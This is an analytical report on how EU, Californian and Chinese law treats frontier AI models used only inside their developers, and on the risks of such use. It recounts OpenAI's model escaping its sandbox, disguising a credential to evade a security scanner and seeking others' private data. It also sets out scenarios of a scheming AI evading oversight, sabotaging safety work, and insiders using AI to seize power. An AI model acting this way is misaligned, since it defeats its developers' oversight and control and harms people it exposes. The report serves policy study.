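# Internally deployed and unreleased frontier AI models under EU, California and Chinese rules

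## What internal deployment means and how the three sets of rules are built

Internal deployment means making an AI model available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The few companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models, usually have their own staff use a new model before customers can, and some models never reach customers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before releasing it.

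The European Union, California and China each have rules that cover some internally deployed and unreleased frontier models but not others. The EU's rules began with products entering a market, California's with developers who train very large models, and China's with services offered to the public. A model kept on a company's own servers can therefore fall under one of these laws, two or none.

Stix and colleagues, writing for the research organisation Apollo Research, count a system as internally deployed when it is available "exclusively" to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) keeps that wording and distinguishes internal deployment from both development and external deployment. During development, engineers are still building a tool and nobody relies on it yet. An internally deployed system already does real work, but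 only for its developer, while an externally deployed one is available to customers or the public.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects the word "exclusively" on the grounds that staff also do safety-critical work with models that outsiders can use. The objection is fair, since a company may sell a model that refuses dangerous requests while its researchers run a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. The narrower definition, which keeps the word, is still more useful for deciding whether a law covers an unreleased model. California's SB 53 avoids the problem by referring to a developer's "internal use" of its frontier models, a phrase that doesn't require the model to be unavailable elsewhere.

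### The states of an unreleased model

"Unreleased" covers several quite different situations.

A model is **in training** while its developer is still adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs. It can matter in law even before it is useful to anyone, because the European Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the start of the large pre-training run, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

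A model is **under test** when people run it to find out what it can do and how it fails. The EU Act does not cover research and testing before release, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

Once employees rely on the model for their ordinary work, such as writing code or analysing experiments, it is **in use by staff**, which is internal deployment in the strict sense. In practice, testing and use overlap. Stix and colleagues expect developers to discover many of a model's capabilities through "dogfooding", or using their own product day to day. Training and use can overlap too. An internal model has no customers who need a stable version, so its developer can keep fine-tuning it while staff work with it, as Kwon and Casper point out.

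A model **shared with selected outsiders** is harder to classify, because its status depends on who the outsiders are and what they want it for. SB 53 explicitly defines "deploying" a frontier model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, but excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer can therefore let a testing institute examine a model without deploying it, but letting a partner company build the model into its own software counts as deployment.

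Finally, a developer may have **shelved** a model, meaning it decided against release but kept the weights. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The definition covers the "storage" of a frontier model as well as its development and use, so it can include a model that nobody is running.

The length of time a model stays internal also varies. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) uses "internal deployment" to cover both temporary and permanent arrangements. GPT-4's internal deployment was temporary. Meta used TestGen-LLM, a code-writing tool, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that every model it makes along the way will probably remain in-house. Their inference rests on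 a mission statement, and the company could change its plans.

### Models and AI systems

The EU Act regulates models and systems separately, and for internal deployment a good deal hangs on the difference. Under *Recital 97*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, a model is an essential component of an AI system but does not amount to a system on its own. Someone has to add further components, and the recital's example is a user interface. (A recital is part of the explanatory preamble to an EU law. Courts use it to interpret the articles.)

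A model is roughly a very large file of numbers, called weights, plus the design that makes sense of them. When a company connects the model to a chat window, it has a system that answers questions. When it gives the same model access to its code, a budget of computing time and permission to start training runs, it has a system that can do research. The second system can affect far more than the first even though the weights are the same, which is why Stix and colleagues put so much emphasis on permissions to read, write and execute.

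Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, the Act applies to providers that place an AI system on the market or put it into service. For general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), which can perform a wide range of tasks and fit into many different systems, the article mentions only placing on the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the Union. On a plain reading, a developer that puts a system into service internally can come under the Act without releasing it, but this route does not cover a bare model. Pistillo argues that the difference matters less in practice because developers nearly always build a model into a system before their staff can get much out of it, but he still regards whether the Act covers internal deployment as an open question.

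Companies have reasons to argue about where a model ends and the rest of the system begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes the case of Clearview AI, an American company that trained facial recognition on up to three billion images. When regulators argued that its system violated privacy rights, Clearview replied that the recognition algorithm was separate from the database of facial data, which would make the algorithm a neutral model. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. The paper attributes these outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law, so the case is better evidence that a company under pressure will make this argument than that the argument succeeds.

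None of this applies in California. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system, with varying autonomy, that infers from its input how to generate outputs capable of influencing physical or virtual environments. This is nearly the same as the EU's definition of an AI *system*, so "model" means different things in the two laws. The Chinese rules instead apply to the service that a company offers.

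### The three regimes

**The European Union.** The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, follows the tradition of EU product safety law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties for providers of GPAI models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises these models, while national authorities oversee most AI systems. Placing a GPAI model on the market triggers the duties. This means first supplying it on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission interprets these terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), but the guidelines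 are not binding and only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, amended other parts of the Act in July 2026 but did not change this trigger.

**California.** SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The state's Attorney General enforces it through civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), and the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports that developers must file. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California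 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the preceding calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and the duties on internal use apply to this group. Neither definition depends on release, but a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model.

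**China.** The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued them jointly with six other government bodies and leads their enforcement. They apply to providers that use generative AI to offer the public in mainland China a service that produces text, images, audio, video or other content. A company that develops or uses the technology without offering it to that public is not covered. Because the Measures contain no compute threshold, model size does not decide whether they apply, and a very large training run can stay outside them for as long as the public has no access to the result.

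### The compute thresholds

The EU and California both use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed to train a model, as a stand-in for how capable the model is likely to be. The measure is crude, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model.

In the EU the threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations. A GPAI model whose cumulative training compute exceeds it is presumed to match the most advanced models, and so to carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from models of that class. Providers of such models have extra duties. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51*, in the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, still uses 10^25,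 although the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Any general-purpose model above it is by definition a frontier model, and the developer has no procedure for arguing otherwise. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. If a developer uses 8 x 10^25 operations on an initial run and another 3 x 10^25 on reinforcement learning some months later, the total is 1.1 x 10^26. The model becomes a frontier model during the later work, when staff may already have been using it for some time. The statute also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

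In a larger run, also hypothetical, a developer plans to use 5 x 10^26 operations evenly over 100 days, or 5 x 10^24 operations a day.

| Running total | When the run gets there | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | within the first half hour | the Commission's rough indicator that a model able to generate language, images or video is a GPAI model |
| 10^25 | end of day 2 | EU presumption of systemic risk |
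| 10^26 | end of day 20 | Californian definition of a frontier model |
| 5 x 10^26 | end of day 100 | run complete, at 50 times the EU figure and 5 times the Californian one |

The model passes both legal thresholds at least 80 days before training ends, and well before any release. The table has no row for the Interim Measures.

Both laws can also apply before a model crosses the compute threshold, because they take account of what the developer plans. SB 53 counts a person as a frontier developer once training has begun, if that person *intends* to use enough compute to pass 10^26. Our developer therefore has that status on day 1, although its model will not meet the definition of a frontier model until day 20. Without the reference to intention, a developer could stay outside the statute for the early part of every run. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks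 of reaching 10^25 or of learning that the model will reach it. Developers allocate computing resources to large runs well in advance, according to the Commission's guidelines (quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*), so a provider can know before the run starts. However, this duty presupposes that the model is bound for the EU market, and a developer with no plans to release anything may well dispute that it applies.

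So how the rules treat an unreleased model depends on who can use it, where, and for what, as well as on the size of its training run. SB 53 treats an outside evaluator differently from a commercial partner, even when both have the same access to the model. Under the EU Act, an office in Paris can matter where an identical office in San Francisco would not. A coding assistant for staff also raises different issues from a model built purely for scientific research.

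## Why a model used only by its developer can be dangerous

An unreleased model can cause harm even though the public can't misuse it. The lack of public access is a good reason to leave internal deployment unregulated, because much of the worry about AI concerns misuse by very large numbers of people. But an unreleased model is often more capable than anything its developer sells, it may run with weaker safeguards, and staff may connect it to the company's code, training runs and other models. It can speed up the development of its successors, and someone can steal its weights. People outside the company may see no sign of any of this until the harm has happened.

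### The newest model works inside first

Every model exists inside its developer before anyone else can use it, so the important questions are how long that period lasts and what staff do with the model during it. GPT-4 was available internally for six months before its release. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI finished its speech generator, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024.

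More recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do. Its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which finished training in July, in August or September, and in September or October. Staff were already using the most capable internal model in their work.

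In April 2025, Stix and colleagues forecast that this period would grow longer. A model that can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, might earn its developer more in-house than on the market, and selling it would give competitors the same help. Anthropic has kept releasing models since then, so for now its newest models stay internal only temporarily.

### Weaker safeguards and known users

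Before releasing a model, a developer normally trains it to refuse dangerous requests and adds filters and limits on use. Staff can start using the model before this work is finished, and some research requires a helpful-only version. Because safeguards often make a model less capable, Stix and colleagues expect pressure to weaken them for internal use. They also point out that companies invest in safety partly to protect their reputation and please customers, which matters less when a model has no customers. They acknowledge that all this is inference, because companies publish little about how they set up their internal models.

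Kwon and Casper explain that a developer may accept the risk because it controls the environment and the users are its own employees instead of anonymous customers. This argument holds for mass misuse, since a fraud ring can't open an account for a model that isn't on sale, and a company can log what its staff do and dismiss anyone who abuses their access.

It works less well against a single insider. Some employees can rewrite a model's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every request, and redirect it on purpose or by mistake. Staff may also fine-tune their own variants, which colleagues then reuse without checking.

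Many users of internal models are AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to a company figure cited in Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Knowing every employee who has access is less of a protection when one model is giving instructions to another.

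### Access to code, training runs and other models

Besides editing code and starting training runs, an internal research system may be able to call other models. Stix and colleagues think it plausible that future systems will hold several such permissions at once, possibly including control of the training or oversight of their successors. Kwon and Casper argue that ordinary checks are poorly suited to such systems. If one system can call others and alter the software they depend on, filtering its inputs or reviewing its outputs covers only one step in a long chain.

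Human reviewers are already struggling to keep up with what the systems do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that AI now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Automated systems do most of the monitoring. Anthropic's figures for August, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, cover more than a billion agent decisions. A monitor that checks every action before the agent carries it out blocked more than 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a human. Nobody outside the company has published a check of these numbers, and the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones the monitor let through.

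### OpenAI's paused internal deployment

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes its staff's early use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. The model often kept looking for a way round restrictions in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

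In one internal evaluation at OpenAI, the task was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark's rules required a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the benchmark's rules, and after about an hour it found a way out of the sandbox and posted its work publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark.

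In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private submissions for the problem it was working on. To get past a security scanner that had blocked its first attempt, the model disguised the credential it was using. OpenAI attributes neither case to a malicious employee, so knowing who the users were would not have prevented them.

OpenAI suspended internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to enter other employees' computing environments, but failed.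 OpenAI restored limited access and by July had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks. All of this is OpenAI's own account, and a replay doesn't reproduce the original session exactly.

The episode partly supports the argument that developers have their own reasons to be careful. OpenAI stopped using a valuable model for a while, apparently without any regulator asking it to. But it acted after the failures, which its existing tests had not caught, and it decided for itself when to resume and what to publish. Another developer facing closer competition might decide differently. Anthropic expects companies to face difficult safety decisions "under competitive and geopolitical pressures" as long as there is no global mechanism for slowing down together.

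OpenAI concludes instead that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should start with limited, monitored use and expand it gradually. This is a serious objection to any rule requiring proof of safety before even one employee can use a model, but a weak one to rules about monitoring or reporting. If some failures appear only in use, tests done beforehand can't tell a regulator about every failure either.

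### Models that help to build their successors

Stix and colleagues define automated AI research as using AI systems to design, train or improve other AI systems. If each improved system then works on the next, progress can become self-reinforcing.

They suppose that algorithmic efficiency normally improves threefold a year, and that an internal AI system raises this to ninefold. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. After t years, efficiency is 9^t times its starting level. Setting 9^t = 3 gives t = 0.5, so the company makes a normal year's progress in six months. The threefold figure comes from a published estimate, while the ninefold one is an assumption.

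Most of the recent figures on how far this has gone come from Anthropic, and they measure quite different things.

| Figure | Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 80% | May 2026 | Share of code merged into Anthropic's codebase that Claude wrote | Anthropic, self-reported |
| 8 times | Second quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic, self-reported |
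| 4 times | March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with AI, against having none | Anthropic, self-reported |
| 26% | August 2026 | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Anthropic's figure, in Mint, self-reported |
| 1.9 times | Since October 2025, against the earlier rate | Growth in Anthropic's benchmark scores | METR's estimate from Anthropic's data, in The Indian Express |

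The share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025. The change is striking, but it shows only who wrote the code, not who decided what to write. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it thinks the true benefit in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated. METR (2026) was more critical of such surveys. Its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report found that the staff survey had little value as evidence about overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and granularity of its questions. METR also faulted the risk report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

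The 26% figure is the share of Anthropic's AI R&D work that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. This is level AL4 on a scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. The share of work at AL4 was below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large chunks under close direction, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records. It acknowledges that the field has no standard method for this and that using AI to assess AI-generated work carries risks, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

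Choosing what to work on remains the models' weak point. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had gone off course and asked various Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session ended, rated the suggestion of the best model, Mythos Preview, above the human choice 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. The first result is encouraging for Anthropic, but it overstates the models' judgment because it covers only moments when the researchers had gone off course.

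METR's November findings are stronger evidence, because outsiders examined data that companies normally keep private. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

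Evidence of a recent speed-up calls for caution. The benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to verify, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR's team disagreed internally, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR gave little weight to employees' claims that the latest model made them 12 times as productive, because people answered casually and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

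Anthropic's earlier estimates were lower. The newsletter writer thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that in September the system card for Opus 5.5, the document published with the model, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. These figures are short of a doubling, but they all indicate a speed-up.

Even a doubling is a long way from runaway progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes feedback loops from self-sustaining acceleration. A feedback loop exists whenever a system's outputs later become its inputs, and AI, like most technologies, has long had such loops. Acceleration is self-sustaining only if AI systems alone are enough to speed up progress, without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. METR's findings don't meet that test, because they rule out *faster*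 growth in compute as the cause but don't show that progress would accelerate if compute stopped growing. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant.

On this evidence, internal models are probably making at least one developer faster, but nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. The speedup already matters for the rest of the world. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its internal models today affects which products it can release tomorrow, and when.

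### Theft of the weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model on other machines, without the developer's monitors, access logs or off switch. The copy retains any training to refuse dangerous requests, but a helpful-only version never had that training. Theft therefore undermines much of the case that an internal model is safer because its users are few and known, since the developer no longer knows who is using it.

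Stix and colleagues list foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves of a model, and note that a rogue employee could also misuse it. They raise these possibilities without examining them fully. By April 2025, 20 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary agreement that includes investing in security to protect "unreleased model weights".

A thief can do more damage with a more capable model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. The statement, which came soon after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, also acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

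### Few signs on the outside

When a company sells a model, customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. Outsiders, including regulators, get no such information about a model used only internally, so they depend on what the developer chooses to tell them. They could see new data centres being built, but progress that comes from better software may not require any.

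Anthropic's unreleased models strengthen the case that its progress has accelerated, though there was already a case without them. thezvi argues that, from public models alone, one could still claim that the pace had not changed apart from a jump with the Mythos model, but that the unreleased models rule this out. The numerical difference is less dramatic than this suggests. Infobae explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku card's 1.7 because METR included unreleased models, but 1.7 is well within METR's own range of 1.5 to 2.8.

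### The two scenarios of Stix and colleagues

Stix and colleagues combine these mechanisms into two scenarios, one in which the AI system itself is the threat and another in which the threat is the people who control it.

Developers could lose control of an internal AI system that is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those they intended. Such a system is scheming when it pursues its goals covertly and strategically. In one scenario, developers give a system the broad task of improving AI research. It does well, perhaps cutting the cost of training to a third, so they give it more computing power and more freedom. It then meets obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal checks and staff who want to change its objective. Quietly working around them brings success, which reinforces the habit, and gaining resources and avoiding oversight gradually become aims in themselves. The system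 could then sabotage safety research or influence the training of its successors. Because research is moving so fast, people have little time to examine each new system before the next one replaces it, and by the time they notice a problem they may be unable to regain control.

For this to happen, the system must be misaligned, hide its misalignment from tests and monitors, and have wide permissions from its developers. Wide permissions are the most plausible of these conditions, given how much work agents now do inside Anthropic. Concealment is harder to establish. Stix and colleagues cite experiments in which models schemed incompetently under controlled conditions. OpenAI's long-running model worked around restrictions to finish a task and tricked an automated scanner, but it openly told the user what it was doing. That behavior is worrying, but it is still quite far from a long-term secret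 plan.

**Undetected concentration of power.** In this scenario the AI system follows instructions, and the danger comes from the people who give them. A company makes very rapid progress through software alone and in effect gains an enormous workforce that it can copy at will. It could then outcompete ordinary businesses in almost any sector, or governments could come to depend on its systems for critical tasks. In the extreme case, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and use it to seize political power. A coup carried out with AI might need only a handful of people, whereas a traditional coup needs the cooperation of many, any of whom may refuse or reveal the plan.

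In this scenario, limiting a model to a few users adds to the danger, although limited access is usually considered reassuring. There is also much less evidence for this scenario than for loss of control. It assumes systems that surpass top human experts in persuasion, cyber operations and military command, and a lead that rivals can't quickly close. Figures on merged code are not evidence of either. Anthropic also expects slower parts of the process to hold back the faster ones, since even very capable AI can't speed up a long drug trial or make an election happen sooner. The case for regulating internal use is therefore stronger if it rests on the loss of control scenario, because developers have already observed some elements of it.

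### The cost to research

Rules on internal use could slow useful work, including safety research. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a computing cost of about 18,000 dollars. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Even so, a law that required official approval for each new internal use could delay this kind of research.

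Whether automation helps safety overall is unclear. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats as open questions whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety and whether oversight can keep pace. Little data is available. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research computing to safety, or about 12% counting only research carried out by AI. The company calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety work depends more on people than on computing. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing between safety and capabilities, but Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusions.

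Disclosure also has a drawback. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His concern about helping others go faster is a reasonable objection to publication, but a weaker one to confidential reports to a regulator, provided the regulator can keep them secure.

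How much a rule would hinder research depends on what it requires. Monitoring agents or reporting serious failures would hinder it far less than waiting for permission, and the larger developers already do some of this. IFP, an American think tank, proposes saving the heavier measures for later. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift computing and staff towards making the research safer or towards putting existing AI to wider use. Ordinary research would continue as before. But it is hard to find a reliable measure for the threshold, since Anthropic calculates the share of research that Claude "leads" from its own records.

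## Deciding whether the EU AI Act covers a model that is never released

The EU AI Act has no article on internal deployment, so whether it covers an unreleased model depends on definitions written mainly for products that companies sell. Suppose a Californian company has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and decided never to release it. Engineers in San Francisco and Dublin use a coding agent built on that model to write training code for the company's next commercial model, which it plans to sell in Europe. Does the company have duties under the Act for the unreleased model?

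The Act could apply by either of two routes. The company may count as having placed the model itself on the market (the model route), or as having put the coding agent, an AI system that contains a model, into service (the system route). Research exclusions may then take the model or the agent out of the Act's scope. In January 2026, Kwon and Casper described key boundaries here as untested, and much depends on a recital and a set of guidelines, neither of which binds a court.

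### The model route

Article 2(1)(a) covers a GPAI model only if its provider places it on the market. Article 3(9), as quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), defines placing on the market as the "first making available" of the model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market "in the course of a commercial activity", with or without payment.

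Our company hasn't obviously done any of this. It gave the model to its own engineers, and in ordinary language a firm doesn't supply a market by equipping its own staff. The words about payment don't change much, because they bring in free chatbots, which still have users outside the company.

Pistillo explores a broader reading in which "supply" means making something available. He borrows two explanations of commercial activity from elsewhere in EU law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, describes it as providing goods "in a business related context". Regulation 2023/1115, on products linked to deforestation, includes goods for use in a trader's own business. On this reading, a company places a model on the market when it lets its staff in the Union use the model for their work.

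This reading is hard to sustain. EU lawmakers passed the deforestation regulation a year before the AI Act and could have copied its definition, but they didn't. The Act also refers to use "on the Union market" when it defines making available but to use "in the Union" when it defines putting into service, which suggests that the two phrases mean different things. The most serious problem is that every business use would count as market placement, so "putting into service" would add only uses unrelated to business. Pistillo concedes this overlap and accepts that interpreters may not pursue the reading because of it.

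The developer could also argue from Article 3(63), which defines a GPAI model by its generality and the range of tasks it can perform, but excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". On this argument, a model that is used for research and never reaches the market stays outside the definition permanently. But this assumes that internal use never counts as placing a model on the market, which the company still needs to prove. If some internal uses do count, the exclusion ends when those uses begin, so Article 3(63) alone can't settle which uses count.

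Recital 97 is more specific, but two of its sentences support opposite conclusions. Under the first, a provider's own model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when the provider builds it into its own AI system and then markets the system or puts it into service. The coding agent fits this description if the company has put it into service. Under the second, the duties for models "should in any case not apply" to a provider's own model used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and also do not affect people's rights.

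The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption takes priority. If the company had connected its model only to a tool that summarises staff meetings, the tool would be an AI system in service, so the model would count as placed on the market. The exemption would normally remove the resulting duties.

Pistillo's main argument is that nearly every useful internal model ends up inside a system and is therefore on the market. The exemption, which he quotes only in a footnote, considerably narrows this conclusion, because a model can be inside an internal system without any duties applying to it.

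### The Commission's example of internal processes

Section 3.1.2 of the European Commission's guidelines lists nine examples of placing a GPAI model on the market. In eight of them, people outside the company get the model, for instance through a software library, cloud service, chatbot or mobile app. In the ninth, a company uses the model for "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties". Internal use also counts if the processes "affect the rights of natural persons in the Union".

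Pistillo cites this example to support his broad reading, but he quotes only the words "used for internal processes". On their own, those words would mean that all internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The full example covers only two kinds of process, and much ordinary office work falls into neither.

The Commission's example mirrors the exemption in Recital 97 but goes further. The recital lifts the duties where a process is not essential *and* affects nobody's rights. The Commission treats the model as placed on the market where the process is essential *or* affects someone's rights. But the recital doesn't say that every internal model outside its exemption is covered. Such a model may still be outside the Act because nobody ever placed it on a market.

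The Commission can reply that the exemption would be redundant if internal models were always outside the Act. Lawmakers would hardly have specified which internal processes to exempt unless they thought the Act covered others. This is probably the best argument for covering unreleased models, and it doesn't depend on a strained reading of "supply".

Section 3.1.3 of the guidelines repeats the integration sentence without the exemption, which, taken alone, would bring the meeting summariser back under the Act. It makes more sense to read the two sections together and apply the conditions in 3.1.2 to both. In discussing models that another company builds into a system for Europe, section 3.1.3 also explains that the European Commission wants all GPAI models used in the Union to comply with the Act.

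The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It also expects the examples to be assessed case by case, so a developer can argue that its internal process is different.

### The system route

The case for coverage is stronger for systems than for models, because the law itself refers to internal use. Under Article 3(11), a provider puts a system into service by supplying it for first use to a deployer or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The engineers in Dublin use the coding agent in the Union for the work the company built it to do. Pistillo points out that the Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the developer. Article 2(1)(a) applies wherever the provider is based, so being based in California does not exempt the company.

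Pistillo thinks it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union", and they could look to the location of the user, the server or both. It is also debatable whether every internal system has an intended purpose. Article 3(12) bases that purpose on the provider's instructions for use, sales material and technical documentation, and an experimental agent may have none of these. Pistillo answers that if a provider intends to deploy a system internally, that is its intended purpose. This seems right for an agent that hundreds of engineers rely on every day, but less so for one that a single team is trying out.

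Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers with an establishment or location in the Union, regardless of where the system was built. Article 3(4) defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", and this definition is not limited to systems bought from someone else. Pistillo thinks the EU-based staff of a foreign developer could qualify. Treating the company as the deployer is more natural, since staff use the system under their employer's authority and not their own. The company would then need an establishment or location in the Union, which an Irish subsidiary would probably give it.

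Article 2(1)(c) goes further and covers providers and deployers outside the Union when someone uses the system's output inside it. Recital 12 lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, and computer code is surely content. Pistillo gives the example of a foreign developer that runs a research system abroad and shares the results with its staff in Europe, who use them. So even if our company cut off Dublin's access to the agent, it might come under the Act by sending the agent's findings there.

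Pistillo doesn't argue that European customers use the agent's output whenever they use a product containing code that it wrote. That reading is unlikely to be right, because it would extend the Act to any foreign manufacturer that designs its exports with the help of AI.

Coverage through output is also limited because Article 2(1)(c) refers only to AI systems. Recital 97 treats a model integrated into its provider's own system as placed on the market, but only if the provider has marketed the system or put it into service. An agent that staff use only in San Francisco has not been put into service for "own use in the Union". The company might therefore owe the duties for AI systems but not those for GPAI models.

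### What the system route brings in practice

The Act's duties for AI systems are light unless the system is high-risk. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, which reproduces a law firm's update, lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management. A coding agent for AI researchers fits none of these categories, but a tool that ranks job applicants probably does, even if the company uses it only on its own applicants. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. The duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

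Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot and to label deepfakes, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. These transparency rules make little difference to engineers who already know they are working with an AI agent.

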